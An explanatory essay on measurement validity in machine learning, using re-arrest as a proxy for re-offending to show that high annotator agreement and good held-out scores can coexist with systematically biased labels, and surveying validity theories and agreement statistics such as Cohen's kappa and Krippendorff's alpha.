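# Measurement validity in machine learning: annotator agreement, outside evidence, and arrests as a measure of crime

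## What reliability and validity mean for a label

Measurement validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users take it to measure. In machine learning, questions about validity mostly concern labels, the recorded answers that a program learns to reproduce, such as whether a comment is toxic, a scan shows a tumour, or a released prisoner committed another crime. A person or institution produces each label by some procedure, and that procedure can give consistent results without measuring what it is supposed to. Psychologists and survey researchers distinguish validity from reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result.

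### Learning from labels

Most systems that depend on labels come out of supervised learning, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, set out as follows. A developer gathers n examples, each a pair (x, y). The x holds what is known about a case, such as a person's age and past convictions, and the y is the label. A loss function puts a number on how far a prediction f(x) lies from the label y. Training then searches a family of functions for the f with the smallest average loss:

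average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A function can do well on this measure by memorising the training examples, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and compute the same average on those. A low average there means that the model can predict the labels of examples it was not trained on.

Both calculations compare predictions only with y. That is harmless when y is the thing of interest. Hardt and Recht give the closing value of the S&P 500 share index as a fairly safe case. Loan default is less straightforward than it looks, because in one public dataset from the US Federal Reserve the "default" variable covers anyone who is 90 days late on at least one account, or who has a new collection account or public record item. Hardt and Recht worry most about predicting whether someone will commit a crime, because the records show only whom the police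 arrested and whom the courts found guilty.

Crime is a construct, something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. An arrest is a proxy, an observable quantity used as the label instead. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes this substitution in COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument that estimates a person's chance of re-arrest for use in decisions on bail, sentencing or parole. The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." The label is therefore re-arrest, while the construct is re-offence, a new crime by a released person. This definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as crimes.

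*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two reasons why developers use proxies. Some constructs, such as true criminal behaviour, cannot be observed. Others could be measured, but practical barriers get in the way. For example, health systems that want to find the patients with the greatest need for care have used the cost of past care as the label, because costs are already on file and detailed assessments of need are not. Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had worse access to care, so the label understated their need.

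### True value, systematic error, random error

The usual way to reason about such gaps is to write a measurement as a sum:

measurement = true value + systematic error + random error

Random error goes in both directions and averages out over many measurements, while systematic error goes in one direction and remains however often one measures. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If someone measures a person many times with an accurate ruler, tilting it a little differently each time, the average approaches the true height. Heights on dating websites have a systematic error: Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues, which found that both men and women overstate their height there, and that men do so more often and by more. Ten thousand profiles would give a very precise average that is too high, and an exaggerated gap between the sexes. A systematic error that differs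 by group distorts the comparisons between groups that many users of labels want to make.

Suppose two annotators (an annotator is a person or model that assigns labels to items) measure the same item and share the same systematic error. Subtract one result from the other:

(true value + systematic error + random error 1) − (true value + systematic error + random error 2) = random error 1 − random error 2

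The true value and the shared systematic error have both canceled out. Any statistic that compares repeated measurements, including every agreement statistic, therefore depends only on the right-hand side. Agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same item the same label, can be evidence that random error is small, but it contains no information about an error that all the annotators share.

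Comparing annotators can reveal errors only when their labels differ. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into parts that belong to the item, the annotator and the occasion. In one of its illustrations, two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One marks the claim true both times, and the other, who lacks the medical knowledge, marks it false both times. Each is consistent, but their disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. An item that misleads everyone in the same way produces no such disagreement. When Chew and colleagues fit one version of their model to 500 pairs of sentences, each labelled by four people, they have no separate answer key, so they count any departure from the consensus inferred from the labels as an error. A mistake common to all four annotators therefore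 enters the data as the truth.

The textbook definition of reliability can mislead in a similar way. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with test scores, defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in "true scores". A true score is the part of a score that would recur every time the measurement was repeated. A stable bias would recur too, so it counts as part of the true score and does not lower the reliability.

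Hardt and Recht equate reliability with low variance but resist equating validity with low bias, because no formal criterion settles whether a procedure captures a concept, and in practice the answer depends on a good deal of expert judgement. Jacobs and Wallach likewise treat validity as a matter of degree, which critical reasoning has to support. When people agree on the construct behind a label, systematic error is still the part of the problem they can quantify.

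Reliability still matters, because labels that change every time somebody reads the file cannot track anything closely. Poor agreement is therefore evidence of poor validity too. Good agreement rules out only one possible reason that a label might be invalid.

### Two groups and two clerks

An invented example makes the sizes visible. Two groups of 1,000 people leave prison. In each group 300 people re-offend, once each. The groups differ in arrest probability, the chance that an offence leads to an arrest, which is 50% for group A and 25% for group B. Police never arrest an innocent person. (Real arrest probabilities vary by crime and place, and real police do make wrongful arrests; these are round numbers for easy arithmetic.)

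| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who re-offend | 300 | 300 |
| Arrest probability | 50% | 25% |
| Re-arrests in the files | 150 | 75 |
| Re-offenders with no re-arrest | 150 | 225 |
| True re-offence rate | 30% | 30% |
| Re-arrest rate | 15% | 7.5% |

Two clerks separately go through all 2,000 files and mark each person "re-arrested" or "not re-arrested". They agree on 1,980 people, or 99%. Most annotation teams would be very pleased with that figure, and it would still be high after correcting for agreement by chance.

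On each of the 20 disputed files, one clerk has made a slip. If the clerks are right wherever they agree, neither clerk's total can be more than 20 away from the correct 225 re-arrests. But 375 people re-offended and have no re-arrest on file, and having more clerks read the files would not find them. Even with every slip corrected, the label matches the truth about re-offending for 1,625 of the 2,000 people, about 81%. Nobody can calculate that figure from the files, because doing so requires knowing about the crimes that led to no arrest.

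The label understates re-offending by 15 percentage points in group A and by 22.5 in group B. The difference between these errors does more damage than their size, because anyone who treats the labels as a measure of crime will conclude that A is twice as risky as B, when the two groups re-offend at the same rate.

Luck partly decides which offenders the police catch, but the missing arrests still bias the measure. With no wrongful arrests, every error leaves a real offence out of the file, so averaging over more people does not cancel the errors. Rereading the files does not reveal them either, because the clerks repeat only the coding of arrests, and the policing happened once, before the files existed. The errors that repetition can reveal depend on which step is repeated, and annotation projects nearly always repeat the last one.

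*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports a case in which labels were highly consistent but agreed poorly with outside evidence. A language model scored 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The organisations and individuals who wrote the submissions had also answered survey questions about the same concerns. Five scoring runs gave almost identical results, with intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when the runs match exactly) of at least 0.994. But the text scores correlated only weakly with the same respondents' survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. Business associations sounded more worried in their submissions than in their survey answers,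 while public authorities showed a smaller or reversed difference.

This does not prove that the scores were wrong. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of attitudes, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina note that their prompt picked up how prominently a text voices a concern, whereas the survey asked how strong the concern was. The scores may be a fine measure of public rhetoric, but a researcher who wanted to measure attitudes and had only the 0.994 would have seen no sign of a problem. Several human annotators offer more protection than five runs of one model, because people have different biases, but that protection is limited. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators can agree while misreading the concept in the same way or interpreting an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

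### Two meanings of "external validity"

The general remedy is outside evidence, which is information about the construct that does not come from the labelling process being examined. For the two groups, it might be a confidential survey that asks released people what crimes they have committed. The name for this kind of check, "external validity", is confusing because it has two established meanings.

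Hardt and Recht use "external validity" to mean how well a score predicts some external criterion. Their example is a measure of creditworthiness, which a lender could judge by how well it predicts default. In this sense, the re-arrest label has external validity if it fits independent evidence of re-offending.

In experimental design, "external validity" refers to whether a finding holds elsewhere. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, defines it as how far findings from a sample apply to the target population and to other populations, outcomes and contexts. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* follows this usage. Researchers there built ImageNot, an image collection that matches the well-known ImageNet in scale and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make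 it. They found that popular model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. The institute's page counts this as evidence of external validity, though the matching rankings don't show whether either set of labels is correct.

A label can easily have one of these two properties without the other. Suppose the police in a second city also catch 50% of offenders in group A and 25% in group B. A model from the first city will predict re-arrest there just as well, so it generalises, but it will be just as wrong about re-offending. A label may also fit independent evidence closely in one city and badly in another where the police work differently. Hardt and Recht themselves reproduce the psychologist Samuel Messick's list of six aspects of validity, which has separate entries for "generalizability" and "external". Describing the two properties plainly, as fit with outside evidence and generalisation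 to other settings, avoids confusing them.

### Why a good held-out score establishes neither

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), three conditions are enough for the average loss on a held-out test set to be a good estimate of the average loss on further draws from the same distribution: the test data played no part in building the model, the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are plenty of them. Each draw pairs an input x with a label y, so the test measures how well the model predicts the label and doesn't check the label against outside evidence. Any larger conclusion, about the broader concept or about other problems, needs extra assumptions with evidence of their own.

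A held-out score can be badly misleading about the first of these, as the two groups show. Suppose one model predicts the re-arrest rates, 15% for everyone in A and 7.5% for everyone in B, and another predicts the true re-offence rate of 30% for everyone. We can score both by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better.

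| Model's prediction | Error against re-arrest labels | Error against actual re-offending |
|---|---|---|
| 15% for A, 7.5% for B | 0.098 | 0.247 |
| 30% for both | 0.135 | 0.210 |

A developer can compute only the middle column, where the model that is wrong about crime scores better. This can happen even when all three conditions for a sound held-out test hold. The test labels come from the same arrests as the training labels and carry the same systematic error, so a model scores better by reproducing that error. Collecting more files doesn't help because, as Hardt and Recht put it, a model with more data gets better at capturing the flawed target.

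Fairness checks on held-out data have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a hiring model on past employees' performance reviews, then tests whether it treats groups equally on a held-out part of the same data. If the reviewers marked one group down, the paper explains, the model can pass the test because the fairness metric inherits the bias in the reviews.

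A held-out score doesn't show whether a model will generalise to another place or period, because the held-out examples come from the same place and period as the training examples, as the condition of a single fixed distribution requires. Suppose the first model is used in a city where the police catch 40% of offenders in both groups. If people there re-offend at the same 30% rate, the files will show a re-arrest rate of 12% in each group, but the model will still predict 15% and 7.5%. *REFORMS* notes that many machine-learning studies make claims about real-world use without reporting whether their test sample matches the population the model would be used on.

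## Stating what a label is supposed to measure

A label can be right or wrong only relative to a stated definition of what it is supposed to measure. The word "re-offending" is too vague to serve as that definition, because people use it for anything from murder to fare dodging. A team that wants to check a re-arrest label has to decide what it means by "re-offending" before it can count errors.

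### From a broad idea to a score

Political scientists have the same difficulty with "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, deal with it by separating four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the version that a particular researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. For re-offending, the levels might look like this:

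| Level | Re-offending |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "going back to crime" |
| Explicit definition | A released person commits a new misdemeanor or felony within two years |
| Indicator | Whether police records show a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years |
| Score (the label) | 1 or 0 for each person |

Researchers also move back up the levels when the scores look odd. Some countries in Central and South America scored well on democracy because they held fairly free elections, although their armed forces still controlled whole areas of policy. Some scholars therefore added to the definition of democracy that an elected government must have real power to govern.

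Suppose a critic objects to a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000. The scorers may have applied their definition badly, or the critic may want a different definition, such as one that includes social equality. Adcock and Collier count only bad application as a problem of measurement validity. They want people to argue about the definition too, but separately, because when a word has competing meanings, a score can be valid under one and invalid under another.

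COMPAS defines recidivism as a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years, which is an indicator where a definition should be. Read literally, this definition makes the label correct about recidivism apart from clerical errors. But the COMPAS documentation, as Jacobs and Wallach quote it, also describes this kind of risk assessment as "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending." It is fairly easy to check whether a tool predicts re-arrest, but whether it predicts reoffending also depends on everything that happens between an offence and an arrest.

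### What the re-arrest definition assumes

False arrests and crimes that lead to no arrest are only part of the gap between this definition and re-offending. Anyone who treats the label as a measure of re-offending accepts all of these:

- The right acts count. American law calls less serious crimes misdemeanors and serious ones felonies. An arrest for shoplifting and an arrest for murder both score 1, and ten arrests score the same as one.
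- Somebody notices the offence, and the police make an arrest. Otherwise the offender scores 0.
- The police arrest the right person. An arrest requires suspicion and not proof, and it still counts under this definition if prosecutors later drop the charge.
- The arrest is for something the person did after release. "New" describes the arrest, so an arrest for a burglary from years earlier could count unless someone checks the date of the offence.
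- Two years suits the decision. A bail hearing is about the period before trial, which is often much shorter, while a parole board may care about a longer one.
- The person was free to offend for the full two years. Someone who spends 18 months of them back in prison for missing parole appointments has little chance of scoring 1.
- The records are complete, including arrests in other states.
- Offenders in every group face the same chance of arrest, if anyone is going to compare the groups.

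Which acts to count and how long the window should be are decisions about the definition, and data alone cannot settle them. The other assumptions are factual claims that outside evidence can support or refute.

The choice of definition changes how many labels are wrong. This example returns to group A, the invented 1,000 people of whom 300 re-offend once each, but drops some of the simplifications. Forty of the 300 re-offend only after the two-year window ends. Police arrest half of the other 260 within the window, but six of these 130 arrests happen in another state and never reach the files, which leaves 124. Police also arrest 20 people who have not re-offended, some by mistake and some for old crimes, so the files show 144 re-arrests. Of the 260, 50 commit a violent crime, and 30 of those 50 are among the 124.

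| What the label should capture | People who did it | Wrongly marked 0 | Wrongly marked 1 | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any re-offence, at any time | 300 | 176 | 20 | 196 |
| Any re-offence within two years | 260 | 136 | 20 | 156 |
| A violent re-offence within two years | 50 | 20 | 114 | 134 |

The labels are identical in all three rows. If they are meant to measure any re-offence, they miss most offenders and give a total that is far too low. Most of the people they flag did nothing violent, so as a measure of violent re-offending the total is almost three times too high. A developer who has not chosen a row cannot know whether the labels count too many people or too few.

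### Rival accounts of validity

Researchers who have defined a concept still need a standard for deciding whether a label measures it. Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", but there are fewer theories behind them, mostly from psychological and educational testing.

Testers used to validate a test by correlating it with a criterion, such as later job performance. This works as long as everyone accepts the criterion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) consider the case where nobody has an adequate criterion. They imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates a rather easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than the test result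 is, so it makes little sense to judge the test by the rating.

Cronbach and Meehl instead rely on what they call a nomological network, the system of laws that connects a construct to observable things and to other constructs. Suppose a tester proposes test X as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers rate them, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the rival explanation that X measures academic ambition. The tester judges X by whether the whole pattern fits the current theory of anxiety, not by any single correlation.

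"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" shows how to put rough bounds on a test's validity. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative minimum for the relevant share. Creativity would therefore account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation.

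Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object in *The concept of validity* that a sketchy network fits too many constructs. Many things besides intelligence might go up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour, so those two relations cannot show which of them a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded that psychology's networks were vague, but replied that constructs become more definite as research adds to the network. People first judged temperature by touch, for example, and the thermometer later replaced touch as the standard because its readings fitted a wider set of regularities. But according to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed this 1955 programme of research, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

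A network for re-offending has the same problem. We might expect re-offending to be more common among young people and people with long criminal records. If re-arrests follow that pattern, this is only weak evidence that they measure re-offending. Police may also pay more attention to young people and people they already know, so a label that measured only police attention could show the same pattern.

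Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than of the test itself.

Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out part of what it should cover. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that poor readers get low marks even if they know the subject. Re-arrest has both problems, because it omits undetected crime and varies with policing.

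The most disputed part of Messick's theory is that the social consequences of testing count as evidence about validity. A harmful result counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose judges use a risk score and detain more people from one neighbourhood than from another. If people there commit more crime, Messick would treat the result as a problem of social policy. If the police make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, the measurement is flawed and the harm counts against its validity.

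Some measurement specialists object that including values and consequences in validity makes the concept too broad. Messick replies that values are already present, because a name such as "competence" implies a judgement and prompts people to act on it, and that stating them openly lets people debate them. That is a good reason to examine consequences, but it doesn't show that one word should cover both what a score means and whether anyone should use it.

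Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, keeps both questions within validity but separates them more clearly. Evidence for an interpretation does not automatically justify a use that relies on it. Bad consequences can rule out a use without necessarily discrediting the interpretation. Kane's method is to set out the whole argument from an observation to a decision and then look for the weak steps. Brennan (2013), in a commentary on Kane's paper, names four kinds of step, which fit the re-arrest label as follows:

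1. Scoring: the 1 in the file correctly records an arrest.
2. Generalization: the person would probably have received the same label in another comparable two-year period.
3. Extrapolation: the label shows whether the person committed a crime.
4. Decision: the rule that turns a predicted risk into release or detention is a good one.

The two clerks in the earlier example agreed on 99% of the files, but their agreement is evidence only about scoring. The case against using arrests to measure crime is mostly about extrapolation.

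Borsboom (2009), in a review of a handbook on educational measurement, objects that Kane's approach could support any kind of interpretation with any kind of evidence, which makes it hard to see what it has to do with measurement in particular. That is a fair description, though Kane does not accept an interpretation as valid if it is poorly defined or depends on doubtful assumptions. The profession has largely sided with Messick and Kane. The testing standards of three American professional bodies, quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for their proposed uses.

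Borsboom and colleagues propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The definition doesn't include consequences or networks of correlations. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, says this makes validity a property of instruments, whereas Messick treats it as a property of inferences.

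Causal claims of this sort are very hard to establish, particularly when nobody can observe the attribute. Borsboom and colleagues accept this but deny that it matters to the definition of validity. They compare validity to truth, because a statement can be true even if nobody knows how to check it. Validation is the separate activity of finding out whether a measure is valid, and they think it should concentrate on how the attribute affects the scores.

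### Where the accounts part over arrests

Offending and policing both cause arrests, but on a literal reading the re-arrest label still meets the two conditions that Borsboom and colleagues set, because offending exists and committing a burglary raises a person's chance of arrest. In the original version of the example, which had no wrongful arrests, every re-arrest in group A came from a real offence.

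Group A's re-arrest rate was twice group B's, although both re-offended at the same rate. Offending causes none of that difference, so the label can be valid for differences within a group and invalid for differences between groups. The label lacks what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which roughly means that group membership can affect a score only through the attribute being measured.

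For Messick, whether the effect of policing on arrests is a flaw in the label depends on the purpose. A sheriff who wants to forecast how many people the county jail will book next year needs to predict arrests, so the effect of policing is part of the target. Messick similarly says that if a job requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, the reading in a test helps to predict job performance and is not a flaw for that purpose. A judge who wants to know whether someone will commit a crime does not need to predict the effect of patrols. Kane would accept the sheriff's argument but reject the judge's at extrapolation, the step from arrests to crimes committed. Cronbach and Meehl would be more likely to revise the interpretation. If arrests rose with patrols while offending stayed the same, they would have reason to say that the label measures something closer to contact with the police.

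None of these theories justifies concluding from the re-arrest rates that group A commits more crime. They differ on whether "valid" describes a label or a claim made with it, and on whether consequences belong in the definition. Kane's method is probably the most useful for judging a set of labels, because it requires people to write down the step from arrest to offence. The best thing to investigate at that step comes from Borsboom and colleagues, and it is the process that leads from an offence to a record.

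### How this literature reached machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach wrote for computer scientists, many of whom had never heard of measurement modelling. A measurement model is a statistical model that connects something unobservable to things people can observe. One of Jacobs and Wallach's simpler examples links socioeconomic status, s, to a person's income, i. A researcher who uses recorded income, î, as a proxy for status makes two assumptions:

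s = i (status is the same thing as income)

î = i (the records of income contain no errors)

Together these assumptions give s = î, which treats the proxy as if it were the construct. The first assumption fails for a wealthy artist with a low income, whose status is higher than the equation implies. The second failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

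The same notation works for arrests. Let c be 1 if a person re-offends and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if the police re-arrest that person and 0 if not. Using re-arrest as the label for re-offending amounts to assuming c = a. A less restrictive model gives re-offenders a probability p of arrest and everyone else a probability w:

probability of re-arrest = p × c + w × (1 − c)

The assumption c = a is the special case in which p is 1 and w is 0. In the original two groups, w was 0, but p was 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the same 30% re-offence rate became 15% and 7.5%. Writing out the model shows that someone needs to find p, but does not give its value.

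Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between a construct and its measurement. They combine ideas from several disciplines, including Messick's attention to consequences, into seven aspects of validity that developers can examine. They also apply the argument to fairness itself. People who seem to be arguing about which formula measures fairness often disagree about what fairness is. That is a dispute about values, and putting it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people a system affects to take part.

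Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to evaluations of generative AI. They adopt a version of Adcock and Collier's four levels and complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the measuring instrument. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give only a broad definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own understanding, and they might disagree about questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype.

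Their main example is a measure of how much a system's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then specifies linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measure is the number of times these patterns occur. The team makes all of these decisions before it chooses annotators, writes their guidelines and runs pilot studies.

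Working in this order makes it easier to tell what kind of mistake someone has found. If a colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition needs work. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, and the definition may be fine. This order also lets people without technical training object while they can still follow the discussion. Someone with a disability might point out that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning, but would have far more trouble spotting that omission in a finished classifier. Similarly, defence lawyers and victims' groups could argue about which crimes should count as re-offending before a developer codes the answer as ones and zeros.

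In one substantial departure from Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues use the tests of validity to examine the definition as well as the instrument. Adcock and Collier keep disputes about the background concept outside measurement validity. The broader approach seems better for labels. Under the narrower one, a team that defined recidivism as re-arrest and recorded every arrest perfectly would have no validity problem, even if everyone who used its scores took them to be about crime.

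Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they have heard in conversation. When people ask why checking a measure against a labelled dataset isn't enough, Wallach and colleagues reply that this tests only one narrow kind of validity, and that a set of labels can be in common use without anybody having validated it. Other people say they already think about their assumptions. The reply is that writing them down should then be little trouble and will help others check them. Wallach and colleagues admit that persuading the field to work this way would take a lot of effort. They support their framework with argument and worked examples, but no trial comparing teams that follow it with teams that don't, so how much it improves labels in practice is still unknown.

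## Measuring agreement between annotators

After settling on a definition, a team usually tests its labelling procedure by having two or more annotators label the same items separately. This requires only some extra labelling. The agreement figure is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because annotators can agree by chance.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, or observed agreement, is the simplest measure:

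observed agreement = items given the same label by both annotators / all items

For the two clerks who went through 2,000 files, the full counts are:

| | Clerk 2: re-arrested | Clerk 2: not re-arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk 1: re-arrested | 215 | 10 | 225 |
| Clerk 1: not re-arrested | 10 | 1,765 | 1,775 |
| Total | 225 | 1,775 | 2,000 |

Observed agreement is (215 + 1,765) / 2,000 = 0.99.

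Annotators would agree on some labels by chance. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of two people who decide whether a picture shows a guitar without looking at it. Each rolls a die and answers "yes" only on a six. They agree (5/6)² + (1/6)² ≈ 72% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

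kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top line is how far the annotators beat chance, and the bottom line is the most by which they could have beaten it. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. To get chance agreement, take each label in turn, multiply the shares of items to which the two annotators gave it, and add up the results. Each clerk marked 225 files "re-arrested", a share of 0.1125, so:

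chance agreement = 0.1125² + 0.8875² ≈ 0.80

kappa = (0.99 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.95

Kappa defines chance agreement as what we would expect if each clerk handed out labels at random, at that clerk's usual rate. Scott's pi instead pools the two annotators' labels and uses one shared rate. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain the difference with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". They won't agree often, so the advice a client gets may well depend on the analyst, and pi reflects this. But when the two do agree, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists, and kappa partly reflects that. Artstein and Poesio therefore prefer pi, or its relative alpha, for judging whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other annotators. The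 numerical difference between pi and kappa is usually small.

### When nearly every item gets the same label

Suppose two clerks read 100 arrest reports and mark whether each one describes a crime. Both say "yes" to 90 of them. On five reports only the first clerk says "yes", on another five only the second does, and they never both say "no". They agree on 90% of the reports, which sounds respectable. But each clerk said "yes" 95 times, so:

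chance agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

This is the prevalence problem, in which kappa can be very low when one label is very common, even though the annotators rarely disagree. Some researchers call it a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. They show that when one label is rare and both annotators use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In the 2,000 files that share is 215 out of 225, or 0.96, and kappa is 0.95. In the 100 reports the share is zero out of five, so those reports provide no evidence that the clerks can recognise an arrest without a crime behind it.

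The clerks' labels could be mostly right even though kappa is near zero. If all 100 reports describe a crime, each clerk is correct 95 times. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, lists Gwet's AC1 as less sensitive to this kind of imbalance. On the same 100 reports, AC1 is 0.89. A team that picks its coefficient after seeing the results can therefore report either excellent or very poor agreement, which is a good reason to publish the table of counts as well.

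A bigger sample helps if the rare label is the one that matters. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), recommends a sample large enough to produce at least five chance agreements on each category, according to Artstein and Poesio. Two annotators who each use a label 5% of the time would both use it by chance on 0.25% of items, so they would need 2,000 items to expect five such agreements.

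### More annotators and partial disagreement

Cohen's kappa in its basic form takes two annotators, needs a label from both on every item, and treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha drops these restrictions. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the collection, whichever items they belong to. The team chooses how to measure distance. For plain categories, the distance is usually 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, while for numerical scores it might be the squared difference. The clerks' labels have an observed disagreement of 0.01 and an expected disagreement of about 0.20, so alpha is 0.95, the same as kappa.

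The choice of distances matters when some confusions are worse than others. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 remarks into statements, requests for information and checks (questions that confirm something). They confuse a statement with a request six times, and a request with a check six times. If every confusion counts fully, alpha is 0.80. If confusing a check with either of the other types counts half, observed disagreement falls from 0.12 to 0.09 and alpha rises to 0.82. These distances seem fair, but another team could choose others and report a different alpha for the same labels.

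| Measure | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at any set of categories | Luck may explain much of it |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who both label every item with unordered categories | Falls when one label dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps in the data, ordered categories or numbers | Depends on the chosen distances |

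Artstein and Poesio show that, for two annotators with unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of items grows. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case, but kappa equals pi only if each label is used as often by one annotator as by the other, as it is by the clerks.

These formulas test reliability only if the annotators worked independently from written instructions. Artstein and Poesio point out that long-standing collaborators may agree because they know the research's purpose, in which case outsiders could not reproduce the labels from the instructions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) criticizes studies of AI in education in which annotators discuss their disagreements until kappa passes some threshold. Discussion may well improve the labels, but a kappa calculated afterwards no longer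 measures how consistently people apply the instructions on their own.

### Where the thresholds come from

Kappa has no natural threshold for acceptable agreement. Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 that calls values between about 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", and many medical researchers still use it. Computational linguists mostly follow a stricter rule, in which values above 0.8 are good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. The rule reached them through Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), which urged the field to adopt kappa from content analysis.

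Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Krippendorff also assumed that the disagreements were random. People who train a classifier on hand-coded labels use the data for a different purpose, so the observation gives them little reason to treat 0.8 as special. Krippendorff was very cautious about the 0.67 figure from the start, and by 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

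With a fixed cut-off, a trivial difference can also decide whether labels pass. For the 100 remarks above, Scott's pi is 0.7995 and Cohen's kappa is 0.8013, so the same labels fail a cut-off of 0.8 by the first measure and pass by the second. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a good deal to construct this case, and they concede that choosing an adequate level of agreement for a given purpose is "little more than a black art".

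Thomas and colleagues report that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8. Under one protocol for observing student engagement, new observers must reach 0.6 to be certified. Thomas and colleagues also describe classroom videos on which annotators' raw agreement often exceeded 90% but kappa was low, apparently because the annotators marked the same events at slightly different moments. They would rather use agreement statistics to find where annotators disagree than to accept or reject a dataset. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide whether to use the labels, and the consequences of a wrong label in the intended use are a better guide than a cutoff based on a remark from 1980.

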